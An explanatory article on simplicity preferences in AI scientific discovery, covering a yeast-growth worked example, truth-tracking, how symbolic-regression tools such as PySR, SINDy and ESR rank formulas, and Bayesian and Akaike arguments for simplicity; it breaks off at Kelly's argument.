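# Simplicity preferences in AI scientific discovery systems and whether they track truth

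## What simplicity and truth-tracking mean in automated discovery

Automated scientific discovery is the use of computer programs to find laws, formulas and explanations in data. Many hypotheses usually fit the same measurements, so a program needs another way to choose among them, and designers and users often choose simplicity. A simplicity preference is any tendency of a system to choose a simpler hypothesis over a more complex one that fits the data about as well. Scientists have long had the same preference, known as Occam's razor, and philosophers still dispute its justification. In automated discovery, the question is whether this preference leads to the law that produced the data or to a pattern that depends on which data the system saw and how it was tested.

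### A worked case

In 1913 T. Carlson published hourly readings of the amount of yeast in a growing culture, which the University of Arizona's *Data Set for CHAPTER 2* lists from hour 0 to hour 18. Suppose a program receives only the first seven. Two formulas come close to all of them, where t is the time in hours:

- y = 12 · e^(0.45t)
- y = 665 / (1 + 68 · e^(−0.54t))

The short formula describes exponential growth, in which the yeast multiplies by the same factor every hour, about 1.57. The longer one is the logistic formula. It rises almost exponentially at first, then levels off at a ceiling, here 665, which biologists call the carrying capacity. Rose-Hulman's *Notebook to support Exercise 3.4.8, modeling yeast population growth* compares a logistic formula with Carlson's readings.

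| Hour | Measured | Short formula | Longer formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 18.3 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 27.6 |
| 3 | 47.2 | 46.3 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 75.2 |
| 5 | 119.1 | 113.9 | 119.4 |
| 6 | 174.6 | 178.6 | 181.5 |
| 10 | 513.3 | 1,080 | 508.7 |
| 18 | 661.8 | 39,534 | 662.3 |

Up to hour 6, the short formula fits slightly better than the longer one, with squared errors that add up to about 53 against 72. The longer formula could fit as well with other constants, but the early readings barely constrain its ceiling, and the value 665 comes from the later ones. A program with only the seven readings through hour 6 would therefore have good reason to report exponential growth. The short formula's predictions are wrong by a factor of two by hour 10 and by a factor of 60 by hour 18.

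Given all 19 readings, the same program with the same simplicity preference would drop the exponential because it no longer fits. A simplicity preference only affects the choice among hypotheses that fit the data, so its influence depends heavily on which data the program gets.

### Two kinds of system

Equation-search programs perform symbolic regression. In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of the formula, such as a straight line, and the computer finds the numbers. In symbolic regression, the computer also searches for the form. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to early AI programs such as BACON. BACON looked for ratios, products and differences of measured quantities that stayed constant (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*).

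In the basic loop, the program proposes candidate formulas built from variables, constants and operations such as addition or the exponential. It fits each candidate's constants to the data, compares the candidates by their error and usually also by their size, and repeats. Many programs breed new candidates from old ones by mutation, recombination and selection, a method that *VERaiPHY* (2026) describes as genetic programming. At the end, the program often reports a list of formulas, and a person or a rule still has to pick one. In *SymbolFit* (2024), one run of the widely used program PySR on a small test dataset returned 46 formulas, with complexity scores from 1 to 60.

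An AI scientist is a language-model agent that proposes hypotheses, runs tests or analyses and reports conclusions with little human help. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and its scaffold is the surrounding software that supplies tools, prompts and a working loop. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) has a typical two-loop design. In the inner loop, a director agent tests a single hypothesis by sending queries to sub-agents that run code, analyse data, search the literature or fetch specialist data. The outer loop selects the next hypothesis, and a scientist edits the proposals unless the system is in autonomous mode. Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* is simpler. According to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), its agent proposes a change to some code, trains a model briefly and keeps the change only if a chosen score improves.

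King uses the term "AI Scientist" more strictly, for systems that integrate substantial parts of the scientific cycle. He includes the robot Adam, which used formal logic to reason about yeast genes years before today's language models. The stricter use is reasonable because a program can write a paper without testing anything. But the preferences of the newer language-model systems are the hardest to inspect. An equation-search program chooses among formulas by a criterion its designers wrote down, whereas a language-model agent chooses among sentences, may pick its own data and tests, and can favour one explanation over another for reasons that appear nowhere in its code. An agent can also run an equation search as one of its tools.

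### Four senses of "simple"

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls the word "simplicity" vague, and in automated discovery the word covers at least four different quantities.

Most equation-search programs measure a formula's simplicity by counting its symbols, and the count depends on how the formula is written. *SymbolFit*, for example, scores formulas before simplifying them algebraically, so one function written in two ways can get two scores. Statisticians usually count adjustable numbers instead; the exponential above has two and the logistic formula three. A third measure, description length, adds the information needed to state the hypothesis to the information needed to state the data once the hypothesis is known, so a longer hypothesis or a worse fit increases the total.

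In the last sense, a hypothesis is simple if it assumes few causes or entities in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* calls this parsimony, distinguishes it from the elegance of a theory's statement, and notes that the two typically conflict. For example, before anyone had seen Neptune, astronomers assumed an extra planet to explain irregularities in the orbits of the known ones, which added an entity but kept the laws of motion short. Parsimony can be measured by counting either kinds of things or individual things.

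Counting adjustable numbers and measuring description length can rank the same two formulas in opposite orders. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, showed that a short, smooth formula with one adjustable number can reproduce any dataset as closely as one likes. Such a formula could fit all 19 yeast readings with fewer adjustable numbers than the logistic formula, which has three. But that one number has to encode the entire dataset in its digits. Reproducing the readings to within about two units takes roughly ten binary digits for each, or 190 in all. The logistic formula's constants, 665, 68 and 0.54, take about 25. Its error is never more than eight units, so about three further digits per reading correct it to the same accuracy, for a total near 80. The logistic formula is therefore much simpler by description length. It also gives a prediction for hour 19, where the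 output of Boué's formula depends on digits that no reading fixed.

Causal hypotheses raise the same difficulty, even without formulas. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, gives the example of chimpanzees that avoid reaching for food when an experimenter can see or hear them. One hypothesis is that chimpanzees form beliefs about what the experimenter perceives. This gives a single explanation for many experiments but assumes an elaborate ability. The rival hypothesis, that they merely learn responses to behaviour, assumes less but needs a different explanation for each experiment. Either hypothesis can be called simpler, depending on whether simplicity means fewer explanations or less elaborate abilities. An AI scientist told to "prefer the simplest explanation" has to choose between such measures itself.

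### Tracking the truth

A program can report a true law by luck. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged reprint of a text from 1981, proposed two conditions that exclude luck from knowledge. Let p be something true that a person believes. The person's belief tracks the truth if:

- were p false, the person would not believe it, and
- were p true, the person would believe it.

The conditions concern only situations close to the actual one. Nozick uses an example to show why the second condition is needed even though p is already true. A man floats in a tank while operators stimulate his brain, and they happen to make him believe that he is floating in a tank. His belief is true, and he would not hold it if he were outside the tank. But the operators could just as easily have given him the opposite belief, so he fails the second condition.

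When this idea is applied to machines, a system tracks the truth if it finds the real law and would have given a different answer had the law been different. Nozick's second condition also requires the system to find the same law again when the measurements contain fresh noise or the search has a new random start.

Gause's *The Struggle for Existence* (1934) describes an experiment by the biologist Oscar Richards with two yeast cultures. Richards left one alone, and its growth followed an S-shaped curve and stopped. He replaced the medium in the other every three hours, and its growth stayed exponential. A program that saw only the early hours of each culture and reported exponential growth both times would be correct about the renewed culture. But that report would not track the truth, because the program would have reported the same thing about a culture that was going to stop growing.

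Most epistemologists now reject the first of Nozick's conditions as a requirement for knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. The condition implies that a man can know he has hands without knowing that he isn't a handless victim of a deceiving demon, since such a victim would also believe he wasn't one. That objection concerns the meaning of "know". An engineer doesn't need a theory of knowledge to find out whether a program's output depends on the law behind the data, but does have to specify which alternative laws are close enough to matter.

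### A ladder of success

Discovery systems can succeed to different degrees, and reports of success often leave the degree unstated. From weakest to strongest:

1. *Fit to seen data.* The hypothesis matches the data that the system used to find it. Both yeast formulas do, up to hour 6.
2. *Fit to held-out data.* It matches further data of the same kind and range that the search did not use. Had the reading for hour 3 been missing, either formula would have filled the gap well.
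3. *Extrapolation.* It holds outside the range of the data, as the logistic formula does at hour 18 and the exponential does not.
4. *Structural recovery.* It has the actual form of the law or mechanism that produced the data, beyond matching its outputs.
5. *Correct mechanism.* It identifies the things and processes that produce the regularity, and so what would happen if somebody interfered with them.

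The first two levels together make up predictive fit. Bartlett and colleagues report that participants at a Royal Society meeting in April 2025 thought measures of predictive fit were insufficient, because a formula that interpolates well may still extrapolate badly or make no physical sense.

For the yeast, even the fourth level is doubtful. A logistic curve is symmetrical about its midpoint, but Gause's own yeast curve from 1930 was slightly lopsided, and he accepted the formula only as a first approximation. The formula does not help on the fifth level. Gause warned that the shape of the curve cannot reveal what limits growth, and turned to experiments. Plenty of sugar remained when growth stopped, which rules out starvation under those conditions. Richards found that the yeast's own alcohol killed the young buds, and that adding 1.2 per cent of alcohol at the outset cut the final population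 to 65 per cent of normal. Klem, using another medium, saw no such effect below 3 per cent, but Gause's own results agreed with Richards's. Mazzoleni, Landi and colleagues (2015), in *A novel process-based model of microbial growth*, studied cultures that received fresh sugar over long periods and attributed their declining growth to self-produced toxic compounds other than alcohol. The same S-shaped curve is thus compatible with several causes, and the simplest causal explanation, a single poison, may be correct only under some conditions.

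A system can also reach one level and miss a lower one. A program that chose the logistic form from seven readings but put the ceiling at 2,000 would have a better form than its rival but still extrapolate poorly. More often, a system predicts well but lacks the underlying explanation. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites experiments in which neural networks learned to predict the paths of planets accurately without acquiring Newton's mechanics.

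### Where preferences come from, and how to study them

An imposed preference is one that designers write into a program, for example as a penalty on equation length. A learned preference arises from a network's architecture and training, and nobody wrote it down as a rule. Between them, the two can enter a system at six points:

- a penalty on complexity
- a limit on what the search may try
- the training of a network
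- the wording of a prompt
- the reward that a system receives for its results
- the judge, human or machine, that ranks competing hypotheses

How a simplicity preference enters a system affects how a designer can change it. A designer can delete a penalty and run the search again, but can't do the same with a learned preference because no line of code specifies it.

Formal arguments can show that a simplicity preference helps under stated assumptions, but not that a given laboratory meets those assumptions. The most direct test of whether a system tracks truth is to generate data from a law the experimenters choose, called a planted law, then change the law and see whether the system's answer changes with it. However, people tend to plant the kind of law they already know how to write. Real measurements avoid this problem but introduce artifacts, which are regularities that come from how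 people collected, selected or processed the data. The true law behind real measurements is also often unknown, or so famous that the system may have gotten it from its designers or training text.

Experiments can measure a learned preference in neural networks and language models by having them choose between hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Benchmarks for law-finding agents also let the agent decide which measurements to take, which tests whether it can find one that would separate two rival hypotheses, such as the hour-18 reading. Traces, the step-by-step records of what agents wrote, did and observed, can show whether an agent ever considered a rival hypothesis or ran a test that its preferred hypothesis could have failed, but they seldom establish whether that hypothesis was true.

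## How equation-discovery programs are made to prefer simple equations

Equation-search programs differ in how they are built to measure simplicity and in how much accuracy they give up for it. Two programs that both prefer simple equations can therefore return different ones from the same data.

### Genetic search

Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes how PySR breeds formulas. PySR stores a formula as a tree in which every operator, variable and constant is a node. The exponential yeast formula, written as 12 · 1.57^t, has five nodes: the multiplication, the power, the two constants and t. By default, a formula's complexity is its number of nodes. The search runs as follows:

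1. PySR creates several separate populations of small random formulas.
2. It draws a few formulas at random from one population and usually selects the best of them.
3. It copies the selected formula and changes the copy, for example by swapping an operator or deleting a branch. Occasionally it exchanges branches between two selected formulas instead.
4. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population. Replacing the oldest and not the worst helps to keep the population from settling too early on one form.
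5. After many such changes, PySR simplifies the formulas algebraically and adjusts their constants to the data.
6. It records the most accurate formula it has found at each complexity, moves some formulas between populations and starts again.

The program doesn't simplify formulas until step 5 because the search can reach some good formulas only through redundant ones. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but changing one x to y turns it into x·x − x·y.

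The traditional way to make such a search prefer short formulas is to add a fixed charge for each node:

penalised error = prediction error + λ × complexity

PySR offers this penalty, but its *API Reference* gives the default strength as zero. By default, PySR multiplies a formula's error by a factor that grows with the number of recent formulas of the same complexity. If there are many 20-node formulas, their scores get worse, which helps both shorter and longer formulas. This spreads the search over all complexities without favouring short formulas as such. In a default run, the simplicity preference therefore comes mainly from a limit of 30 nodes and from how the final equation is chosen.

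### Choosing one equation from the Pareto front

The records from step 6 yield the Pareto front, the set of equations that no other candidate beats on both accuracy and simplicity. Along the front, error falls as complexity rises. Users commonly look for the bend in this curve, after which adding nodes improves accuracy only slightly.

PySR's score is a measure of how steeply the error falls. Take two neighbouring equations on the front, a shorter one with error E₁ and complexity C₁ and a longer one with error E₂ and complexity C₂. The longer one's score is

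score = (ln E₁ − ln E₂) / (C₂ − C₁)

Because of the logarithm, the score depends only on the ratio of the errors. Halving the error with one extra node gives a score of 0.69 whether the original error was large or small.

PySR's *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data* gives an example with 100 noise-free data points and five input variables. The planted law is y = 2.5382 cos(x₃) + x₀² − 0.5, and the run produced six equations:

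| Equation | Complexity | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.432 | 1 | 42.354 | 0 |
| x₀² | 3 | 3.437 | 1.256 |
| x₀² − 0.281 | 5 | 3.358 | 0.012 |
| x₀² + cos(x₃) | 6 | 1.368 | 0.898 |
| x₀² + 2.457 cos(x₃) | 8 | 0.246 | 0.857 |
| x₀² + 2.538 (cos(x₃) − 0.197) | 10 | 0.000 | infinite |

For example, the score of x₀² is ln(42.354 / 3.437) / 2. PySR picked the last equation, which is the planted law rearranged, since 2.538 × 0.197 ≈ 0.5.

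The user can choose among three selection rules. One selects the equation with the lowest error, and another selects the one with the highest score. The default selects the highest-scoring equation among those whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest. These rules can select very different equations. If the search had stopped at eight nodes, the highest-score rule would have selected x₀², which omits the cosine. The default rule would have excluded x₀², because its error is 14 times the lowest, and selected the eight-node equation.

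The score can also fail when a quantity doesn't depend on the inputs, so the right equation is a constant. A constant is the shortest possible equation, and the shortest equation on the front scores zero because it has no shorter neighbour. Any longer equation with a smaller error therefore outranks it. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2026) identifies this flaw and reports that default PySR returned a more complex formula every time it was given a constant plus noise.

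Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, objects to the whole procedure because a Pareto front does not specify how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Users therefore have to supply their own rule for picking an equation, and the rule can radically change the result, as the eight-node example shows.

### Sparse regression

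SINDy, short for "sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics", restricts the search much more tightly. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced it in 2016 to find equations for how a system changes over time. The user writes a library of candidate terms, and the program looks for an equation that adds up a few of them, each multiplied by a coefficient. For the yeast culture, the library might contain 1, y, y² and y³. SINDy then takes four steps:

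1. It estimates the rate of change, dy/dt, at each time from the measurements.
2. It finds the coefficients, one per term, that best reproduce those rates.
3. It sets every coefficient smaller than a chosen threshold to zero.
4. It fits the surviving terms again and repeats step 3 until no more terms drop out.

The threshold is the simplicity preference, since a higher one leaves fewer terms. But its effect depends on the units of measurement. The logistic yeast formula with a ceiling of 665 obeys

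dy/dt = 0.54 y − 0.00081 y²

With a threshold of 0.01, SINDy would delete the y² term, which makes growth level off. Refitting the remaining term to perfect hourly data for all 18 hours would give exponential growth at about 0.06 per hour. If the user instead recorded the yeast as a fraction of its ceiling, z = y/665, the same law would be dz/dt = 0.54 z − 0.54 z², and SINDy would keep both terms. A preference for few terms can therefore remove a real effect even when the data are perfect, though rescaling the terms before thresholding avoids this error.

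The library is the stronger restriction. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering physical laws with parallel combinatorial tree search*, note that sums of preset terms usually can't express complicated formulas. The method can't find an unknown constant inside a function, such as ω in cos(ωt), unless the library already contains the right value. Making the library very large doesn't solve this, because the method then generally fails to keep the equation sparse.

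### Exhaustive search and description length

*Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) presents ESR, a program that replaces random search by building every possible formula up to a set number of nodes. ESR fits the constants of each formula, then ranks the formulas by description length instead of looking for a bend in the curve of error against complexity.

ESR first lists the possible tree shapes. Each node takes zero, one or two inputs, so four nodes can be arranged in 81 ways, but only four of these make a valid formula. ESR then fills each valid shape with every possible combination of symbols. With eight symbols and up to ten nodes, this produces 5.2 million formulas. Many of them are the same function written differently. For example, θx and x/θ become identical once the program has fitted the constant θ. After ESR removes the duplicates it can detect,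 134,234 distinct formulas remain. The number of formulas grows exponentially with the number of nodes, so ten nodes is close to the practical limit.

The description length of the data D, with the help of a formula, is

L(D) = −ln 𝓛(θ̂) + k ln n + Σⱼ ln cⱼ − (q/2) ln 3 + Σᵢ [½ ln Iᵢᵢ + ln |θ̂ᵢ|]

The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. The terms have the following meanings:

- **−ln 𝓛(θ̂)** is the information needed to state the data once the formula is known. The likelihood 𝓛 is the probability of the measurements according to the formula, with its constants at their best-fitting values θ̂. A worse fit makes this term larger.
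- **k ln n** is the information needed to state the formula's form. The formula has k nodes and uses n distinct symbols, and specifying the symbol at each node takes ln n nats. All adjustable constants count as one symbol.
- **Σⱼ ln cⱼ** covers whole numbers that arise when ESR simplifies a formula, such as the 2 in 2x when it rewrites x + x.
- **−(q/2) ln 3 + Σᵢ [½ ln Iᵢᵢ + ln |θ̂ᵢ|]** is the information needed to state the values of the q adjustable constants.

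The last item comes from a trade-off in rounding. Stating a constant θ in steps of size Δ takes ln(|θ|/Δ) nats, plus ln 2 for its sign. Larger steps take fewer nats, but they move the constant further from its best value and worsen the fit. The Fisher information Iᵢᵢ measures how sharply the fit worsens as constant i moves. The total is smallest when Δ = √(12/Iᵢᵢ), and substituting that step size gives the expression above. A constant that has to be set very precisely therefore adds more to a formula's total. If the rounding step is larger than the constant, ESR sets the constant to zero.

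For example, the power law θ₀·x^θ₁ has five nodes and four distinct symbols: multiplication, power, x and the constant. Encoding its form takes 5 ln 4, or about 6.9 nats. Adding a straight-line term gives θ₀·x^θ₁ + θ₂·x, which has nine nodes and five distinct symbols, so encoding its form takes 9 ln 5, or about 14.5 nats. To be preferred, the longer formula must therefore improve the log-likelihood by about 7.6 nats, making the data roughly 1,900 times more probable, plus enough to offset the penalty for its third constant.

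The 7.6-nat penalty is the same for any amount of data, so the preference for the shorter formula weakens as measurements accumulate. With ten measurements, the longer formula must improve the fit by an average of 0.76 nats per measurement to offset the penalty, but with 10,000 it needs only 0.00076.

Bartlett and colleagues also applied the formula to 32 measurements of the expansion rate of the universe, where x stands for one plus the redshift, a measure of how far back in time the light originated. Two of their candidates differ only in whether the exponent is fixed:

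| Formula | Fit | Form | Constants | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₀·x² | 8.36 | 5.49 | 2.53 | 16.39 |
| θ₀·x^θ₁ | 8.35 | 6.93 | 5.08 | 20.36 |

The best value of the free exponent was 2.03. Allowing the exponent to vary improved the fit by only 0.01 nats and added a penalty of 3.99 nats, so the fixed exponent scored much better.

The principle selects the shortest description of the data, which is not necessarily the true law. Bartlett and colleagues write that it is "not wedded to the notion that there exists a 'true' hypothesis", and they expect it to choose a formula shorter than the one that generated the data when data are few or noisy. Treating brevity as evidence of truth requires a separate argument.

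### Bayesian symbolic regression

Bayesian symbolic regression starts from a different question, namely how probable each formula is given the data, and arrives at a similar criterion. For a formula m with constants θ and data D,

p(m | D) ∝ p(m) × ∫ p(D | m, θ) p(θ | m) dθ

The prior p(m) is the probability of the formula before anyone sees the data. The integral averages the formula's fit over all plausible values of its constants. A formula with many constants may fit very well for one combination of values and badly for most others, so its average fit can be low whatever its prior.

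Computing the integral exactly is usually impossible. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo use an approximation known as the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. Apart from a term that is the same for every formula, it gives

−ln p(m | D) ≈ −ln p(D | m, θ̂) + ((q + 1)/2) ln N − ln p(m)

where q is again the number of adjustable constants and N the number of measurements. The extra 1 accounts for the unknown noise level. Each additional constant costs ½ ln N, which is about 1.2 nats with 10 measurements and 3.5 with 1,000.

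The BIC penalizes a formula only for its constants, so the prior has to account for the formula's form. Without the prior, all formulas would start out equally probable, and nearly all the probability would go to long formulas because they vastly outnumber short ones.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo estimate their prior from a collection of existing formulas. They measure how many times each operation appears in a formula on average, and how much that number varies. They then take the least committal distribution that reproduces both figures:

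p(m) ∝ exp[−Σₒ (αₒnₒ + βₒnₒ²)]

Here nₒ is the number of times operation o appears in the formula, and αₒ and βₒ are weights fitted to the collection. A formula with four logarithms gets a low prior if such formulas are rare in the collection, even when it has few nodes. According to Ruan and colleagues, the formulas came from Wikipedia, which helps the program with equations from physics but hurts it on equations invented for tests.

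A designer can also write a prior by hand. Brence, Todorovski and Džeroski (2020), in *Probabilistic Grammars for Equation Discovery*, generate formulas from rules that each have a probability. In their simplest example, an expression gains another variable with probability p and stops growing with probability 1 − p. Each variable is x with probability q and y with probability 1 − q. The probability of x + y is then p(1 − p)q(1 − q), and that of x + y + y is p²(1 − p)q(1 − q)². If p and q are both one half, these probabilities are 1/16 and 1/64. Lowering p strengthens the preference for short formulas. Because p is a probability, it is easier to interpret than an arbitrary penalty.

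Desmond points out that description length also contains a prior of this kind. Minimising it is effectively the same as maximising the Bayesian probability with a prior that lowers a formula's log-probability by k ln n nats. That prior ignores how the symbols fit together. It gives sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) the same probability because they contain the same symbols, although sums of sines are common in physics and nested sines are rare. Desmond and his collaborators built a different prior that learns the probabilities of combinations of operators from a set of published equations. When a combination is too rare for its probability to be estimated, this prior uses a shorter combination.

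The choice of prior mattered in a search for the energy function behind inflation, a proposed burst of expansion in the very early universe. Only three measured numbers constrain that function. With the k ln n prior, the top-ranked function was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which has only six nodes and no adjustable constants but is unlikely to follow from any sensible theory of particle physics. With a prior learned from published theories of inflation, the top-ranked function was θ₀(θ₁ + log(φ)²). It looks more like physics, partly because the prior favors functions that resemble what physicists have already proposed, which would also put a truly new kind of law at a disadvantage.

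Bayesian programs can also report more than one formula. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's program samples formulas in proportion to their probability, so a user can see whether one formula is much more probable than the rest or several incompatible ones are about equally probable. They report that the latter is usual in real datasets, which a program that outputs only one formula would not show.

### Language models as proposers

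In some recent programs, a language model proposes the equations. LLM-SR, which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the model a description of the problem and its variables. The model writes an equation as a short computer program with unspecified constants. An optimiser fits the constants, and LLM-SR scores the equation by its error on the data. It stores high-scoring equations and includes some as examples in later prompts.

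When an equation-discovery program uses a language model to propose equations, its preference for simple ones has several sources. Part of the preference is learned, because the model tends to propose forms that resemble those in its training text. Part comes from the prompt, which may include an instruction to keep the equation short, short examples, or variable names that suggest a textbook formula. Mentioning a yeast population, for instance, could lead the model to the logistic formula before it has used any measurements. The score adds an explicit preference only if the designers include length in it. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo argue that methods based on language models still depend on ad hoc measures of fit and complexity, as older methods do.

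A learned preference may favour familiar formulas over short ones. Ruan and colleagues describe an example in DGSR, a pre-trained network that proposes formulas. They attribute its performance to the many polynomials in its training data. It almost always failed on fractions such as (x + 1)³ / (x² − x + 1), which closely resemble polynomials over the range of the test data.

### When a failed search looks like evidence for simplicity

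A program can only rank the formulas that its search has reached. Desmond illustrates the problem with a benchmark of 100,000 noise-free data points generated by a function of one variable. ESR and five other programs looked for the function. At complexity 7, ESR's error dropped almost to zero with the formula

y = 0.3989 · 0.6065^(x²)

The two constants are very close to 1/√(2π) and 1/√e, which makes this the standard normal density, or bell curve. Among the other programs, only Operon, which uses genetic search, found it, in a longer form with complexity 11. PySR, DataModeler, FFX and QLattice did not.

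Lack of computing time does not seem to explain the failures. According to Bartlett and colleagues, PySR and DataModeler each ran for ten hours on 24 processor cores and had already reached the same results after five hours. ESR needed about 150 processor-hours, compared with 240 for each of the other two programs.

Up to complexity 5, the other programs' best formulas were as accurate as ESR's. Beyond that, they found only marginal improvements, although the exact law has only seven nodes. The front was flat because the search had failed, but it looked just like a front from data that a short formula describes well. Someone looking at it would reasonably conclude that extra nodes add little and that a five-node approximation is sensible.

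The benchmark covers one easy dataset, and ESR's developers ran it with the other programs mostly at their default settings, so we can't tell from it how often such failures happen. It also tests only search, because data without noise have no likelihood and so no description length, and the programs were compared on plain error instead. But PySR also did worse than ESR on the noisy expansion-rate data, where it matched ESR up to complexity 6 and then missed formulas that fitted better by up to 2 nats.

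An exhaustive search that stops at ten nodes cannot find a law that needs 14. Description length offers a partial check on whether the limit is high enough. If the lowest description length at each complexity falls and then rises before the limit, longer formulas are unlikely to do better. If it is still falling at the limit, the search has probably stopped too early.

### What the user still decides

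Even the most principled of these methods leaves choices to the user, and each can change which formula counts as simplest. The most basic choice is which operators a formula may use. If tan is available, tan(x) takes two nodes. Otherwise, the same function has to be written as sin(x)/cos(x), which takes five. In the search for the inflation function, using a second set of operators with the same data and learned prior changed the top-ranked formula to θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ).

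PySR also lets users set the complexity of each symbol. One example in its documentation assigns two to division and three to an exponential. Cranmer defends this on the grounds that the simplest expression is the one the user finds easiest to interpret. The dilogarithm function, for example, is familiar to particle physicists but very strange to people who study fluids, and he suggests that it may also be a better guess in particle physics. This is a reasonable case for using expert knowledge, but two experts who choose different settings can get different laws from the same dataset.

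The user's estimate of the measurement noise also affects how strongly the program prefers simple formulas. For the usual Gaussian noise, the log-likelihood depends on squared errors divided by the squared noise level, so stating half the true noise level multiplies every difference in fit by four. An improvement of 2 nats becomes 8, enough to outweigh the 7.6-nat penalty for the extra complexity of the nine-node formula in the earlier example. Overstating the noise shrinks differences in fit, so the program reports formulas that are too short.

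The remaining choices include the size limit, the running time, the selection rule, SINDy's library and threshold, and the collection of equations used to learn a prior. An AI scientist that runs an equation search can make all these choices itself. PySR now comes with a file of instructions for AI agents, which its developers condensed from the documentation and hundreds of forum threads.

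## Arguments for and against simplicity as a guide to truth

A designer who builds a simplicity preference into a program needs a reason to expect better results from it. Philosophers and statisticians have offered several, but they don't all mean the same thing by "better". Some arguments concern the probability that a hypothesis is true, others the accuracy of its predictions, and one the number of times a researcher has to change theories.

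### The automatic razor in Bayesian statistics

Many Bayesians think probability theory already contains a simplicity preference, so nobody has to add one. Suppose a coin lands heads 6 times in 10 tosses. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair. The other is that it has an unknown bias, with every chance of heads between 0 and 1 equally probable before the tosses.

A fair coin gives exactly 6 heads in 10 flips with probability 210/1,024, or 0.205. If the bias is unknown, the probability is averaged over all possible biases, which gives 1/11, or 0.091, for any number of heads. The ratio of these probabilities, called the Bayes factor, favours the fair coin by about 2.3 to 1. For 9 heads, the fair coin's probability is only 10/1,024, while the unknown bias still gives 1/11, so the Bayes factor favours the unknown bias by about 9.3 to 1.

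The unknown-bias hypothesis does worse in the first comparison even though its best value, 0.6, makes 6 heads 1.22 times as probable as a fair coin does. It does worse because it also allows values such as 0.1 and 0.95, which make 6 heads very improbable. Averaged over all the allowed values, the probability of 6 heads is only 36 per cent of what it is at 0.6. Statisticians call this reduction the Occam factor.

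Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, recounts that Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys gave simple laws higher priors by hand in 1921. Around 1980 other statisticians noticed that averaging penalises flexible hypotheses even when the priors are equal. Fowlie's example compares two laws for a falling object, one with a term in time squared and one that adds a term in time cubed. Four measurements favour the shorter law by about 120 to 1. Most of that comes from the third measurement, which contributes a factor of 18. By then two measurements had roughly fixed the shorter law's two constants, so it made a sharp prediction, while the longer law still had one constant left to fit.

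The result depends on what the user assumes about the extra constant. Fowlie let the cubic coefficient vary by about 50 metres per second cubed. If the cubic term stood for a slow drift in the strength of gravity, only tiny values would be plausible. The two laws would then make almost the same predictions, and the Bayes factor would be close to 1. The same happens with the coin. If the unknown bias can only lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the Bayes factor for the fair coin after 6 heads falls from 2.3 to 1.04. The automatic razor therefore penalises hypotheses that spread their predictions widely. It can leave a long formula unpenalised if the formula has no adjustable constants.

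A more basic objection is that the argument works only if the simple hypothesis has a real prior chance of being exactly true. Giving "fair" and "biased" equal priors puts as much probability on the exact value 0.5 as on all other values together. Someone who spread the prior evenly, with no special place for 0.5, would never conclude that the coin was exactly fair. Assuming that an exact value has a real chance of being true is reasonable for coins and often for exponents in physics, but the justification comes from what people already know about coins and physics.

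A favourable Bayes factor also doesn't mean that the method tracks the truth. With ten tosses, it favours the fair coin for any result from 3 to 7 heads. A fair coin gives such a result 89 per cent of the time, and a coin with a 60 per cent chance of heads does so 82 per cent of the time. A program that used this rule would therefore favour the fair coin almost as often when the coin was biased in this way as when it was fair.

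### Predictive accuracy

Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, used no priors and drew instead on a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. Norton (2021), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, calls their paper "quite a revelation" for philosophers, who had treated simplicity as a matter of insight, not calculation.

A formula nearly always fits the data used to set its constants better than it will fit new data, because the constants have adapted partly to noise. Akaike showed that, under fairly general conditions, the log-likelihood overstates future performance by about one nat for each adjustable constant. Subtracting that amount gives an estimate of predictive accuracy:

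estimated accuracy = ln 𝓛(θ̂) − q

where q is again the number of adjustable constants. An extra constant is worth having only if it improves the fit by more than one nat. The table applies this rule and the Bayes factor to the same coin.

| Heads | Bayes factor | Gain in fit from a free bias (nats) | Akaike's rule prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 2.3 to 1 for fair | 0.20 | fair |
| 9 of 10 | 9.3 to 1 for biased | 3.68 | biased |
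| 60 of 100 | 1.1 to 1 for fair | 2.01 | biased |
| 600 of 1,000 | about 20 million to 1 for biased | 20.1 | biased |

The methods give different answers for 60 heads in 100 tosses because they estimate different things. Forster and Sober's argument is about accuracy, and a false hypothesis can be more accurate than the alternative. Suppose a coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time. After ten tosses, someone who assumes the coin is fair will be wrong about the probability of heads by 0.01, while someone who uses the observed frequency will typically be wrong by about 0.16.

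Akaike's rule can also select a hypothesis that is more complex than the truth. If a coin is fair, the rule will still select the hypothesis of an unknown bias about 16 per cent of the time, however many tosses there are. This does little harm to predictions, because the estimated bias will be very close to 0.5. But an equation-search program that used the rule would keep adding terms that aren't in the law.

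### Fewer changes of mind

The philosopher Kevin Kelly defends a preference for simplicity without assuming that simple theories are more probable. He concludes that a researcher who always prefers the simplest theory compatible with the data will reach the truth with the fewest changes of mind in the worst case.

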